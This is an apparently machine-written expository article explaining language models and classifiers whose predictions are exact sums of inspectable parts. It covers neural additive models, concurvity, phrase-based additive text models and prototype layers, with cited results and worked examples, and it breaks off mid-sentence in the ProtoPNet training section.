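# Language models whose predictions are exact sums of inspectable parts

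## What it means for a prediction to be a sum of parts

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given what comes before it. Nearly all current language models are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic on millions or billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the model can print its parameters, but it is much harder to work out from them why the model gave one word a higher probability than another. The field of interpretability exists largely because of this difficulty.

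Some researchers design the network so that each output is a sum of terms, rather than studying a finished network. Each term belongs to a part that a person can inspect, such as an input feature, a vector stored for a word, a learned example or a labelled topic. An *additive decomposition* is a way of writing an output as a sum with one term for each part. A part's *contribution* is the amount it adds to an output score on one input.

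The idea is far older than neural networks. In linear regression the output is $y = a_0 + k_1x_1 + \dots + k_nx_n$, and feature $i$ contributes $k_ix_i$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why people can read such a model. The features are things someone observed or measured, each coefficient gives the size and direction of an effect, and addition keeps the effects apart. (Even here there are traps. When two features rise and fall together, as Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out, the coefficients stop being a good guide to what each one contributes.)

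### From text to probabilities

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For example, *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) uses a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has an *embedding*, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model learns in training.

A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions in the text, and then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. The last layer's output at each position is the *hidden state* $h$, a vector that summarizes the token there and its context.

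One linear step turns the hidden state into scores. A matrix $W$ has a row $W_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary, and the score of $y$, its *logit*, is

$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y .$$

*Softmax* then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}} .$$

The step from $h$ to the logits is linear, so splitting the hidden state into a sum of vectors also splits every logit into a sum. If $h = v_1 + \dots + v_m$, then $\ell_y = v_1^\top W_y + \dots + v_m^\top W_y$. Several of the language models in this family get their sums this way. They use a transformer to process the context and constrain which parts can make up $h$.

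Training adjusts the parameters to lower the *cross-entropy*, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) .$$

*Perplexity* is $e^{\mathcal{L}}$ and can be read as a number of equally likely options. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/20 would have a cross-entropy of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20. Lower values are better for both measures.

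### A small example

Hewitt and colleagues motivate their design with the unfinished sentence "The CEO believes that", after which language models tend to give "he" a higher probability than "she". Suppose, with invented numbers, that two parts contribute to the logits of these words. The first adds 2.0 to "he" and 0.5 to "she". The second subtracts 0.5 from "he" and adds 0.5 to "she". The totals are 1.5 for "he" and 1.0 for "she". Since $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, "he" gets 4.48 / (4.48 + 2.72), or about 62%, of the two words' combined probability.

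Because the prediction is a sum, we can calculate what it would be without any one part by subtracting that part. The share of "he" would be 82% without the part that favours "she" and 27% without the part that favours "he".

In every model of this kind, the contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. The part that favours "she" lowers the probability of "he" by about 20 percentage points when the other part is present, and by about 23 (from 50% to 27%) when it acts alone. The probabilities also depend only on differences between logits. A part that added 3.0 to the logits of both words would leave their 62–38 split unchanged, while taking probability from every word it did not boost. A large contribution to "he" therefore means little until it is compared with what the same part contributes to the alternatives.

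### Explanations computed after training

The usual way to get contributions is to train an ordinary network and compute them afterwards. A *post-hoc attribution* is a method of this sort, which assigns parts of the input or the network a share of a prediction. Four such methods come up repeatedly as the competition for built-in sums, for example in the comparison by Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*:

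- Input times gradient multiplies each input value by the rate at which the output changes when that value changes slightly.
- Integrated gradients averages that rate along a path from a blank baseline to the real input, then multiplies by the distance travelled.
- LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the results.
- Shapley sampling adds the words in many random orders and averages the change in output each word makes when it arrives.

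These methods can disagree on very simple cases. Take a toy classifier whose score is the smaller of 1 and $a + b$, where $a$ is 1 if a review contains "awful", $b$ is 1 if it contains "dreadful", and both are 0 otherwise. If the review contains both words, a small change to either value leaves the score at 1, so input times gradient gives both words zero. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each word 0.5. LIME gives each word a value from near 0 to 0.5, depending on how much it discounts copies of the review with more words removed. All of these values are calculated correctly, but the methods measure different things about the same function. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make the general complaint in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a gradient measures the response to an infinitesimal change, while a person usually wants to know what would happen if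 the word were gone.

### Testing an explanation by deleting words

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. It differs from plausibility, which is the degree to which people find the explanation agreeable. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, proposed two tests of faithfulness that have since become common. Let $m(x)$ be the probability the model gives its predicted class on text $x$, and let $r$ be the words the explanation ranks highest. Then

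$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text with those words deleted and $m(r)$ is the probability when only those words remain. Say a model calls a review positive with probability 0.90. Deleting the two top-ranked words brings that down to 0.40, and the two words alone give 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 (high is good) and sufficiency is 0.05 (low is good). Sufficiency can go below zero, when the model is surer of its answer on the kept words than on the whole text.

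The number of words to delete is arbitrary, so people average the scores from several choices. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, while Wang and colleagues use every step from 10% to 90%, so raw scores from the two papers are not comparable.

The benchmark's results show why faithfulness needs to be tested separately from agreement with human judgment. DeYoung and colleagues scored three rankings of the words in movie reviews for one classifier. Attention weights, which are the mixing proportions the attention operation uses, agreed better than LIME with the passages that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on their measure of agreement). But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking), so it was the better guide to which words affected the model's prediction.

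Deletion tests have a known weakness. A review with half its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so a drop in probability may come as much from the unusual text as from the missing words. The scores also depend on the underlying model, as DeYoung and colleagues note, which makes it risky to compare explanations of different networks. They offered the tests as a starting point and called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

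### The case for building the explanation in

The best-known argument against post-hoc methods is Cynthia Rudin's. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

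A model that matches another's outputs may still compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, and a program using only those two could produce much the same scores. Rudin argues that the fitted model therefore could not show whether COMPAS depended on race, and she does not claim to know what COMPAS computes.

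The first half of this argument holds only for explanations in Rudin's sense, where a second model stands in for the first on every input. An attribution explains only one prediction, and it can be numerically exact. The scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and on the baseline, and newer post-hoc methods also achieve exact sums. The second half, about COMPAS, applies better to attributions, because an explanation can reproduce the right numbers and still misdescribe how the model got them.

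Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add an experiment. They took an image classifier for handwritten digits and added faint noise to a digit. The predicted probability moved by no more than 0.0001, yet the post-hoc explanations changed considerably. One can object that a network may have a steady output and a jittery gradient, in which case a jittery explanation is an accurate report. The objection is fair, and it pushes the blame from the explanation method onto the network, which is roughly where these two authors want it. Their remedy is to train a network of the form

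$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where the $h_i(x)$ are a few readable features and a neural network computes the coefficients $\theta_i(x)$ afresh for each input. The coefficients are then both the explanation and the thing the model predicts with.

They also point out that if the coefficients can depend on the input in any way, the model is "surely no more interpretable" than an ordinary deep network, because all the complexity has moved into $\theta$. So they add a penalty to the training loss that keeps the coefficients nearly constant around each input. Accuracy on digits fell only slightly, from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting, but they did not test on text.

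Madsen and colleagues make the case for language models in particular. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it does not encourage hidden states to split into meaningful units or the model to respond sensibly to a missing word. Post-hoc methods then look for structure that training did not encourage. Madsen's team works at Guide Labs, a company that builds inherently interpretable models. Whether such models lose accuracy is a separate question. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth in many cases, but most of her evidence comes from tables of meaningful features such as age or number of arrests, and raw text does not come in that form.

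### Four questions to ask of every design

"The prediction is a sum" can describe very different machines, and exactness alone proves little about any of them. Four questions separate them:

1. What are the parts?
2. Are the parts the same in every context?
3. What sets their weights? (A *weight* is the number that scales a part before the model adds it in.)
4. Is there a *remainder*, something left of the output or hidden state after subtracting the named parts?

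The parts determine what a reader can inspect. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) describes models for tabular data that have one curve per input feature, and a reader can plot every curve. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a language model with *prototypes*, which are learned vectors that each stand for a group of similar training examples. A reader has to infer what a prototype means from the examples near it.

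Parts that stay the same in every context are worth studying because what we learn about them also applies to inputs nobody has tried. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with the CEO sentence. Their Backpack model stores several fixed *sense vectors* for each word, so someone who finds the one that favours "he" can shrink it in every context at once.

Backpacks, B-cos language models and PRISM have the same problem with their weights as self-explaining networks. All three compute the weights from the input with a deep network, and none trains with the stability penalty. Their sums show how much each part contributed, but explaining why a part got a large weight on one sentence and a small one on the next still requires explaining an ordinary transformer.

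A remainder is a practical compromise that lets the model use information the named parts miss. Its size on a given prediction indicates how much of that prediction those parts don't account for.

| Design | Parts | Same in every context? | What sets the weights | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive models | One curve per input feature | Yes | Nothing: each curve's value goes straight into the sum | None, apart from a constant |
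| Prototype classifiers | Learned prototypes, each with a fixed score for each class | Yes | Similarity of the input to each prototype | None in the basic design |
| Backpack | Several sense vectors per word | Yes | A transformer applied to the whole text | None |
| B-cos networks and language models | Pixels or token embeddings of the input | No: what an input adds depends on everything around it | The whole network, which acts on each input as a single matrix | None; the network has no bias terms |
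| PRISM | A few active prototypes out of a large bank | Yes | Similarity of the hidden state to each prototype | Yes |
| Steerling-8B (the model of Madsen and colleagues) | Concepts: internal directions paired with human-readable labels | Yes | How strongly the model activates each concept on this text | Yes |

Unlike the other models in the table, a B-cos language model can count the same word towards a class in one sentence and against it in another. In a Backpack or in PRISM, context can strengthen or weaken a part, but the weights are never negative, so a part that favours "he" over "she" does so wherever it is active. Nobody can catalogue the parts of a B-cos model in advance, and each explanation holds only for the text that produced it.

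## Neural additive models: one small network per feature

The most direct way to make a prediction split into parts is to let each piece of the model see only one input. Statisticians have long built models like this, under the name *generalized additive models*, or GAMs:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the features of one case, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the model's expected outcome, and $b$ is a constant. Each $f_i$ is a *shape function*, a curve that turns the value of one feature into a contribution. The *link function* $g$ puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a quantity such as a house price, it leaves the value unchanged. If every curve is a straight line, the model is ordinary linear or logistic regression.

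Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that predicts death in intensive care has $b = -2.0$, a 12% risk. A patient's age adds 0.8, their temperature adds 0.5 and their blood pressure subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.0, a 27% risk. The age curve adds 0.8 for every patient of that age, whatever their blood pressure.

Older GAMs used splines for their curves, which are smooth functions made by joining simple pieces. More recent ones, called explainable boosting machines (EBMs), sum a very large number of small decision trees, each using one feature. Agarwal and colleagues' *neural additive model* (NAM) instead has a small neural network for each feature, with all the networks trained together on the error of their sum.

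After training, they shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and adjust $b$ to compensate. A positive value on a curve then means that the feature raises the prediction above the baseline, and deleting a curve doesn't push all the predictions up or down.

### Fitting curves that jump

A network with one input only has to learn a one-dimensional curve, which sounds easy. But curves in real data often have sharp jumps, and Agarwal and colleagues found that standard networks smooth them away. They made a toy dataset of 100 evenly spaced inputs, gave each input its own random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 yes-or-no labels for each. The task was simply to memorize those probabilities. A network with 1,024 standard hidden units learned a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data, although it had more than enough capacity. (The problem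 disappeared when they computed each update from the whole dataset rather than a small batch.)

Their fix is a new kind of hidden unit, the *exp-centred* or ExU unit:

$$h(x) = f\big(e^{w}(x - b)\big),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $f$ cuts the output off below at zero and above at a fixed cap. The slope is $e^w$ rather than $w$. At $w = 4$ it is already about 55, and raising $w$ by one makes it 2.7 times steeper, so training can reach a very steep slope in a few small steps. With a cap of 1, such a unit climbs from 0 to 1 over an input distance of about 0.02 and then stays flat, which is close to a step. ExU networks cannot represent anything that standard networks can't. They only make jumpy curves easier to learn.

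They also make noise easier to learn, so the training loss includes restraints:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,l(x,y) + \lambda_1 \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k(x_k)^2\Big] + \lambda_2\,\gamma .$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large contributions, so each feature's contribution stays near zero unless the data support a larger one. The third, $\gamma$, penalizes large parameters. Training also switches off random hidden units (dropout) and sometimes whole feature networks (*feature dropout*). Feature dropout is meant for features that carry the same information. Because any one of them may be switched off, the model does better if it spreads the effect over all of them.

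Agarwal and colleagues ended up with simpler settings than their method suggests. Tuning gave a feature dropout rate of zero on four of five datasets and 5% on the fifth, and ExU units on only two. On one of those two, credit card fraud, ExU units raised the score from about 0.974 to 0.980. On the other, the MIMIC-II intensive-care records, they made the curves visibly jumpier and left the score about the same.

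### The graphs are the model

Once training ends, each network acts as a lookup table from a feature's value to a number, and anyone can plot it. Agarwal and colleagues stress that these plots describe exactly how the model computes a prediction. For MIMIC-II, 17 plots describe the whole model.

Some of the graphs show useful details that a list of important features would not. The graph for PFratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood, has a sudden dip in risk at 332. This is the average value, which someone had filled in for every patient without a measurement, and doctors mostly skip the measurement for patients who seem healthy. The blood pressure graph drops slightly at 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively past those thresholds. A person who thinks a detail is wrong can change the model by redrawing that part of the curve.

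The authors also warn that the graphs are not causal. AIDS lowers the predicted risk of dying, but this does not mean that AIDS protects people. The doctors they asked thought the prediction was probably right, because patients who enter intensive care for other reasons often have something more dangerous.

### What the restriction costs on tables

Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with logistic or linear regression, EBMs, and two kinds of model that can combine features freely: XGBoost, a standard package for boosted decision trees, and a ten-layer neural network. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones (higher is better), and RMSE measures the typical size of an error (lower is better).

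| Model | MIMIC-II deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (RMSE) | FICO credit scores (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

Models that fit a curve to each feature clearly beat linear models on three of the four datasets. NAMs and EBMs perform about equally well, so the main reason to use networks is convenience, because they train with standard deep learning tools and can be built into larger networks. The NAM performs almost as well as the deep network on the two classification tasks, but its error is 5% higher on credit scores and 14% higher on house prices.

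*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found similar results in a wider comparison of nine additive methods, none of them neural, on ten classification datasets. EBMs averaged an AUC of 86.6%, the same as a version of XGBoost that can combine features. But additive methods did worse on some datasets. On MIMIC-II, a random forest, which averages many full-sized decision trees, reached 86.0%, while no additive method exceeded 83.5%.

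House prices are an example of where adding separate effects works poorly. The NAM has one curve for longitude and one for latitude, and the longitude curve jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles. But the increase at San Francisco's longitude also raises the predicted price for every district due north or south of the city. The latitude curve can't correct this, because it applies equally at every longitude.

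### Adding pairs of features

The standard repair is to allow some terms that see two features:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

A reader can plot each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map, and a map of latitude against longitude would solve the San Francisco problem. But each pair of features needs its own map, so 17 features need 136 maps and 1,000 features need almost half a million. The usual tree-based method first fits the single-feature curves, then keeps at most ten pairs, choosing those that best predict the remaining errors. Agarwal and colleagues say the same can be done with networks but did not test it.

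*NeurCAM* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2024) selects its own feature pairs during training. Each two-feature network gets its inputs through a pair of gates. Early in training, each gate passes on a weighted mixture of all the features. The mixture gradually narrows until each gate passes on only one feature, and people can plot the model only after that happens. Because a heat map of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can contain an effect that belongs to $x_1$ alone, Upadhya and Cohen move any such effect back into the single-feature curve.

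*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) loosens the restriction in a different way, using several small networks per feature and a gate that mixes their outputs according to context. The model's output is still a sum with one term per feature, but the mix changes from case to case, so a reader can no longer look up what an age of 70 contributes without knowing the rest of the patient's record. The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola involve the same trade-off.

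### What counts as a feature in a sentence

Tabular data comes with named features, but someone has to choose the features for text. Agarwal and colleagues note that an additive model is interpretable only if its features are.

With the obvious choice of features, one per word, equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, a NAM is exactly logistic regression, however elaborate its networks. Each network only ever receives the inputs 0 and 1, and a straight line can fit any two points. The model also ignores word order, and a sum over single words can't handle negation in general, as a later section proves.

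There are two solutions, and researchers have tried both. One is to use features that vary by degree, so that each network has a curve to learn. The other is to use longer phrases, so that "not good" becomes a single feature.

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes a general version of the first idea, in which the inputs to a NAM are concepts rather than raw features. Another part of the model estimates how strongly each concept is present, and a separate small network for each concept and output turns that strength into a contribution. The final sum is as readable as before, but the concept scores may now not match their labels, and the curves don't show whether they do.

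### Grading answers by their similarity to a rubric

*Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models* (Condor and Pardos, 2024) used graded features to mark short answers in science. Its main dataset has 1,313 answers from middle-school students who were asked whether a glass full of water makes a higher or lower sound than an empty one when tapped, and why. The full glass sounds lower. Experts had scored each answer from 1 to 5 with a detailed rubric.

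The authors took 34 phrases based on the rubric, such as "water is more dense" and "pitch higher in full glass", and 28 single words from those phrases. For each student answer they did the following:

1. They listed every run of one to five consecutive words in the answer.
2. A pretrained network, sentence-BERT, turned each run and each rubric phrase into a vector.
3. They computed the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, between each phrase and every run.
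4. They kept the highest similarity for each phrase as the value of that feature.

An answer becomes 62 numbers, each a rough measure of whether the student expressed a particular idea in some wording. For each feature, the NAM has one curve for each of the five grades, or 310 curves in all.

Weighted kappa measured each model's agreement with the human graders, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The NAM scored 0.717, logistic regression on the same features scored 0.693, and DeBERTa, a transformer that reads the whole answer, scored 0.748. On five science questions from a public dataset, the scores were 0.647, 0.634 and 0.718, respectively. So using curves instead of straight lines added about 0.01 to 0.02, and reading the full text added another 0.03 to 0.07.

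Condor and Pardos report that the NAM does significantly better than logistic regression on the glass question (p = 0.041) and not significantly worse than DeBERTa. Neither result is very solid. The p-value matches a one-sided test, but their hypothesis, that the models do not differ, requires a two-sided test, which would give about 0.08. Their procedure also has only five degrees of freedom, so it can easily miss a real difference, and by their own effect sizes DeBERTa leads by more than one standard deviation.

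The curves show the limits of these features. The two most important features were the words "density" and "higher", and a closer match to "higher" goes with the top grade. But a student who wrongly writes that the pitch is higher in the full glass also matches "higher" perfectly. Other features, such as the wrong claim "pitch higher in full glass", may lower that student's grade. A teacher who reads only the graph for "higher" would misunderstand what earns marks.

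### One fixed coefficient per phrase

*Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023) uses phrases instead. Phrases are difficult to use because there are so many of them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ three-word sequences, and in one of the paper's datasets, sentences from financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occur only once. A model that learns a separate coefficient for each phrase therefore has almost no data for most of them.

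Their method, Aug-Linear, uses a language model to share information between phrases. Each phrase $x_i$ goes through the language model by itself, with no surrounding text, and comes out as a vector $\phi(x_i)$. The classifier then adds up the vectors of all the phrases in a text and applies one learned vector $w$:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b + w^\top \sum_i \phi(x_i) = b + \sum_i w^\top\phi(x_i).$$

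The second form is important because each phrase contributes $w^\top\phi(x_i)$, a number that does not depend on the rest of the text. The developers can compute this number once for every phrase, store the results in a dictionary and discard the language model. They can then classify a new text by looking up the numbers for its phrases and adding them.

In a model of movie reviews built on single words and pairs, "not" and "bad" each have a negative coefficient, but "not bad" has a positive one. If the three contributed −0.4, −1.1 and +2.0 (invented numbers), the phrase would add 0.5 in total. Because $w$ is shared, the model can also score phrases that were not in its training data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on words and pairs only, then compared the coefficients it implied for three-word phrases with people's ratings of those phrases. The rank correlation was 0.71, against 0.49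 for a conventional model trained directly on three-word phrases.

| Task | Measure | Plain linear model | Additive text model | Transformer that reads the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass question (Condor and Pardos) | Kappa | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.748 |
| Five science questions (Condor and Pardos) | Kappa | 0.634 | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Financial news sentiment (Singh and colleagues) | Accuracy | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
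| Rotten Tomatoes reviews (Singh and colleagues) | Accuracy | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| SST2 movie reviews (Singh and colleagues) | Accuracy | 82.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotion in tweets (Singh and colleagues) | Accuracy | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

The plain linear model uses the same rubric features in the first two rows and counts of phrases in the rest. Aug-Linear is four to six percentage points less accurate than BERT, a transformer trained on the same task. Its error rate is therefore much higher, at 7.2% on financial news compared with 2.0% for BERT. The paper's claim that Aug-Linear beats GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-J was not trained on these tasks and scored only 58% on SST2, which has two classes.

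Singh and colleagues used Aug-Linear's prediction when its confidence was high and passed the other texts to BERT. When Aug-Linear handled half of the texts, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point on average. An additive model seems to be nearly sufficient for simple texts.

Phrases help only when the interacting words are adjacent. This was a problem when predicting brain activity in a person listening to stories. Two small regions seemed to respond strongly only when "says" and a word like "me" or "you" were both present, possibly some distance apart, which a list of short phrases can't capture.

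Pair terms can, because they do not depend on distance. The evidence for them on text comes from Upadhya and Cohen, who used word frequencies to cluster texts, or sort them into groups without labels. They scored how well the groups matched the true topics on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged over four datasets. With up to 128 single words, the model scored 0.359. Adding 128 pair terms, chosen from more than 50,000 possible pairs, raised this to 0.455. A standard method that worked directly on a transformer's vectors scored 0.491. The pairs therefore closed almost three-quarters of the gap, although some of the gain may come from having twice as many terms.

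### Equally accurate models, different curves

A NAM's graphs describe exactly how that model predicts. People usually also want to use them to learn what drives reoffending, mortality or a good grade, and for that the graphs must reflect the data as well as the model.

Chang and colleagues show that additive models that perform almost equally well can disagree sharply about a feature's effect. They fitted several to the public data on COMPAS and reoffending in Broward County, Florida. The models' AUCs were all between 74.2% and 74.5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. Race had a strong effect in a spline model but almost none in a variant of the EBM. Length of stay had no effect in one model and a strong, rising effect in another. The NAM that Agarwal and colleagues trained on the same data agrees with the spline model on race, and gives Black defendants a higher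 predicted risk than white or Asian ones.

The ambiguity that Rudin pointed out in ProPublica's model of COMPAS also appears in these models, even though they are interpretable by design. A reader can see exactly how each model uses race but cannot determine from any one of them how much race matters in the data.

Part of the reason is a property called *concurvity*. In the definition of Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, a dataset has perfect concurvity if there are curves $g_1,\dots,g_p$ and a constant $c_0$, not all zero, with

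$$c_0 + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_p(x_p) = 0$$

for every case in the data. Someone can then add these curves to the ones the model learned and change every graph without changing a single prediction. If two features are identical, for instance, then $f_1 = x,\ f_2 = 0$ predicts exactly the same as $f_1 = 0,\ f_2 = x$, and also the same as $f_1 = 5x,\ f_2 = -4x$. In the last version both features seem to have large effects, which almost cancel.

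A check for ordinary correlation does not always catch this. Siems and colleagues drew a random number $Z$ from a bell curve and set $x_1 = Z$ and $x_2 = |Z|$. The two features have zero correlation, because $Z$ is as often negative as positive. But a NAM's network for $x_1$ can turn it into $|x_1|$, which equals $x_2$. NAMs therefore have more ways to shift effects from one feature to another than linear regression does.

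Besides correlation, the choice of fitting method affects the curves. Splines are smooth, so they blur the dip at a PFratio of 332 that other methods find. Chang and colleagues tested the effect of the method by generating artificial outcomes from models with known curves and checking which methods recovered those curves. Each method did best on data generated by a model of its own kind. Tree-based models showed a jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth there. This makes the explanation based on doctors' treatment thresholds a little less convincing, although NAMs, which use no trees, show the same dips in the real data.

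### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

The easiest precaution is to train many models and plot their curves on top of one another, as Agarwal and colleagues do with up to 100 NAMs. Where the curves diverge, the data have not determined the shape. This check can't reveal a bias that all the networks share, so it is worth fitting a different kind of additive model as well.

Siems and colleagues attack concurvity during training. They add a penalty equal to the average correlation, ignoring sign, between the contributions of every pair of features:

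$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j)\big)\big| .$$

Uncorrelated contributions can't cancel one another, so driving $R_\perp$ to zero removes the ambiguity. In the $Z$ and $|Z|$ example, the penalty reduced the correlation between the two contributions from 0.92 to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy. In another test, two features had a correlation of 0.9 but only one affected the outcome, and the penalized NAM usually picked the right one. When the two features were identical, it picked one arbitrarily because the data couldn't distinguish them.

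This penalty makes graphs cleaner by making correlated features compete, which Chang and colleagues consider dangerous. A model that concentrates its effects on a few features can attribute the effect of race to a correlated feature, such as postcode, and show a flat curve for race, so an auditor would see no problem. Deleting the race curve after training, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest for removing bias, would not help, because the effect would be in the other feature's curve. Chang's team found that their more concentrated model also tended to do worse on small groups. On census data, its loss was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall and 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "Other".

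They therefore recommend tree-based models that spread effects widely. (Rich Caruana, one of the authors, helped develop EBMs and co-wrote the NAM paper.) Their final ranking counts spreading as a merit in itself, which is reasonable for someone looking for hidden bias. Someone who wants a short list of distinct causes might prefer the penalty. Feature dropout in NAMs also tends to spread effects. The models predict about equally well, so we can't use the data to choose between these preferences.

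Text makes the problem worse, because features made of overlapping phrases necessarily depend on each other. Each "bad" in a review is either the first word or the end of a two-word phrase, such as "not bad" or "really bad". A model with free coefficients for words and pairs can therefore subtract a point from "bad", add it to every pair that ends in "bad" and to reviews that open with the word, and make exactly the same predictions. Aug-Linear has much less freedom to do this because all of its coefficients come from one shared vector, but how it divides the credit then depends on which phrases the language model represents as similar. The rubric features in the grading model overlap as well. An answer that matches "water is more dense" will usually also match "the density is different" and "density", and how much credit each of the three curves gets depends partly on chance in the network's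 training.

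## Prototype layers in text classifiers

The grading model of Condor and Pardos compares each answer with phrases that people took from a rubric. A *prototype layer* makes the same kind of comparison, but with prototypes learned during training. The classifier ties each prototype to a real training example and scores a new text by its similarity to all the prototypes. The explanation is a list of these examples with a number beside each. For example, a review may be classified as positive because it resembles the positive reviews listed. Most such classifiers choose among a few classes, although PRISM uses prototypes to predict the next token.

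### From a text to a score

The prediction takes three steps:

1. An *encoder*, usually a pretrained transformer, turns the text $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$.
2. The prototype layer computes a similarity $s_j(x)$ between $z$ and each prototype $p_j$.
3. Each class adds up the similarities, after multiplying them by *class scores* $a_{cj}$ that stay fixed once training ends:

$$\ell_c = \sum_j a_{cj}\, s_j(x).$$

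Prototype $j$ therefore contributes $a_{cj}\,s_j(x)$ to the logit of class $c$.

Most of these designs descend from ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced. (Rudin is one of the authors.) Its similarity is

$$s_j = \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the value finite. The similarity is highest when $z$ sits exactly on the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows.

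This example uses the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", with invented distances and $\epsilon = 0.0001$. Each prototype has a class score of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Adds to "positive" | Adds to "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful performances" (positive) | 0.10 | 2.40 | +2.40 | −1.20 |
| "A joy from start to finish" (positive) | 1.00 | 0.69 | +0.69 | −0.35 |
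| "Slow and dull" (negative) | 0.25 | 1.61 | −0.80 | +1.61 |
| Total | | | 2.29 | 0.06 |

The model gives "positive" a probability of 90%. Without the first prototype, the logits would be −0.11 and 1.26, and the probability would fall to 20%. The review's similarity to "Wonderful performances" therefore makes the prediction positive. The arithmetic accounts for the whole prediction, but it doesn't explain why the encoder places the review at a squared distance of 0.10 from that prototype rather than 0.60.

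### Tying a prototype to a real example

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to recognize 200 species of birds, with ten prototypes per species. The encoder turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, and each prototype's score depends only on the cell that matches it best. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a woodpecker-head prototype with a similarity of 6.5, and its wing matched a wing prototype with a similarity of 4.4.

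Training has three stages. In the first, the class scores stay fixed at 1 and −0.5 while the encoder and the prototypes learn together. The loss is the cross-entropy plus two terms, $\lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$. For an encoder that produces one vector $z_i$ per training example, these are

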